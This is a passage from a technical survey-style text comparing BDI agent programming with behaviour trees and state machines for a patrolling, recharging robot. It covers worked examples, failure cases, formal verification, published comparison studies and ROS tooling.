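Suppose a robot patrols a building, recharges when its battery is low, and halts when an operator orders it to. Drives run in the background. A first version of the BDI program needs four plan rules.

| Triggering event | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| New goal: patrol | None | Start driving to the next waypoint; wait for arrival; adopt the goal of patrolling again |
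| Battery becomes low | No stop in force | Drop every other intention; adopt the goal of being charged; adopt the goal of patrolling |
| New goal: be charged | None | Start driving to the charger; wait until charged |
| Operator orders a stop | None | Drop every other intention; halt the wheels |

The order of the steps in the last rule matters because, if the agent halted the wheels first, the robot might reach a waypoint between the two steps, and the patrol could then start a new drive.

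The behaviour tree for the same task is

```
Selector
├── Sequence
│   ├── Condition: stop in force?
│   └── Action: hold the speed at zero
├── Sequence
│   ├── Condition: battery low?
│   └── Action: drive to the charger and charge
└── Action: drive to the next waypoint
```

While the stop is in force, the first branch returns "running", so the tick never reaches the other two. The tree software also has to cancel any drive already in progress.

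The behaviour tree and the BDI program look alike in some respects, since *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) represents BDI programs as trees too, in which some nodes require all their children and others require a choice of one. They differ mainly in when they test their conditions, and this leads to different mistakes. The behaviour tree tests its conditions on every tick, whereas the BDI agent responds when a belief changes and then keeps to its plan.

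| Situation | BDI program | Behaviour tree |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the robot on its way to the charger, then releases it and has it patrol again | Patrols until the battery is flat, because "battery low" is already true and triggers nothing | Goes to the charger, because the next tick tests the battery again |
| Charging lifts the battery just above the "low" threshold | Stays until it is charged | Leaves almost at once, because the condition is now false |
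| The stop signal lasts only while the operator holds the button | Stays where it is until it receives a new goal | Drives off when she lets go |

Each fault is easy to fix. The BDI programmer can add a guard that stops the patrol rule from applying when the battery is low, and a second rule that charges the robot first. The tree's programmer can store "charging until full" and "stopped until released" as variables and test those instead. Robohub's *Introduction to behavior trees* similarly describes trees as easy to compose and modify but less convenient for switching between modes.

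An engineer can easily see from the tree's layout that the stop has priority over everything else. She must also check that "hold the speed at zero" never returns "failure". If it did, perhaps because the motors had not confirmed the command, the selector would try the next branch and the robot would drive.

The BDI program makes it easier to check whether the agent keeps to a goal and why it gave one up. An engineer could use AJPF to check whether a low battery always eventually leads to the goal of being charged, assuming that the operator always releases the robot and restarts the patrol. AJPF would return the first row of the table as a counterexample. Such checks are also possible without a BDI language. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists the GWENDOLEN aircraft agent alongside robots that engineers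 modelled with timed automata, Petri nets and probabilistic state machines.

### Direct comparisons

In *Evaluating BDI Agents in ROS*, Du and Cardoso (2025) used simulation to compare Jason agents with Python programs written for the same three tasks: navigating one robot, dividing work among several robots by auction, and recovering after one robot's navigation agent failed. According to Parmoun and Esfandiari's summary, Python was marginally faster in normal execution but much slower at handling failures. A different Python program might recover faster, so the result is better evidence that Jason makes recovery convenient to write than that Python is inherently slow.

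*Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) compares the two designs on the same task for a mobile robot with an arm, mostly in simulation but with a check on a real robot. The robot behaved the same way under both, but the behaviour tree became easier to maintain than the state machine as the task grew more complex. Neither study compares a BDI agent with a behaviour tree, which is the choice many robot developers would face.

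Parmoun and Esfandiari also report high success rates for Hermes, but they repeated each scenario only five times on the physical robot. Even five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

### Tools and users

Benjumea and colleagues cite a 2024 report that counted more than 3,000 ROS packages and more than 1,250 companies using ROS. Behaviour trees have become part of that ecosystem. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) calls BehaviorTree.CPP the de facto standard for trees in robotics and notes its use in Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2. The library reads trees from text files, so engineers can change a robot's behaviour without writing new code. State machines also have several robust tools, including FlexBe, YASMIN and SMACC2. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics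 Applications* (2022) cites an earlier judgement that the tools for trees were less mature than those for state machines, though this may have changed with the wide use of tree tools since then.

BDI tools are harder to adopt in robotics. In 2017, Fichera and colleagues noted that researchers had proposed many agent platforms but used only a few to program robots. They added that a BDI layer often brings another programming language to a robot, along with the cost of specialists in that language. Their answer was PROFETA, which lets developers write BDI rules and ordinary robot code together in Python.

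Connecting an agent to current robot software can also take work. Parmoun and Esfandiari considered six existing ways to link Jason to ROS and found that all of them supported only ROS 1, although ROS 2 is now the standard for most projects. They wrote their own connection using a Java library for ROS 2. Benjumea and colleagues cite one of the six, ROS-A, as the framework for connecting GWENDOLEN to ROS. Safe-ROS runs on ROS Noetic, the last release of ROS 1, so a company that wanted to use its agent with current navigation software would first have to port the connection and retest it.

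Benjumea and colleagues chose GWENDOLEN mainly because it comes with a model checker, and they acknowledge that its user community is relatively small. They could rely on the language's research group for help during development. A robot manufacturer without that contact would have few other users to ask, and would find it harder to hire engineers who knew GWENDOLEN than engineers who knew behaviour trees.
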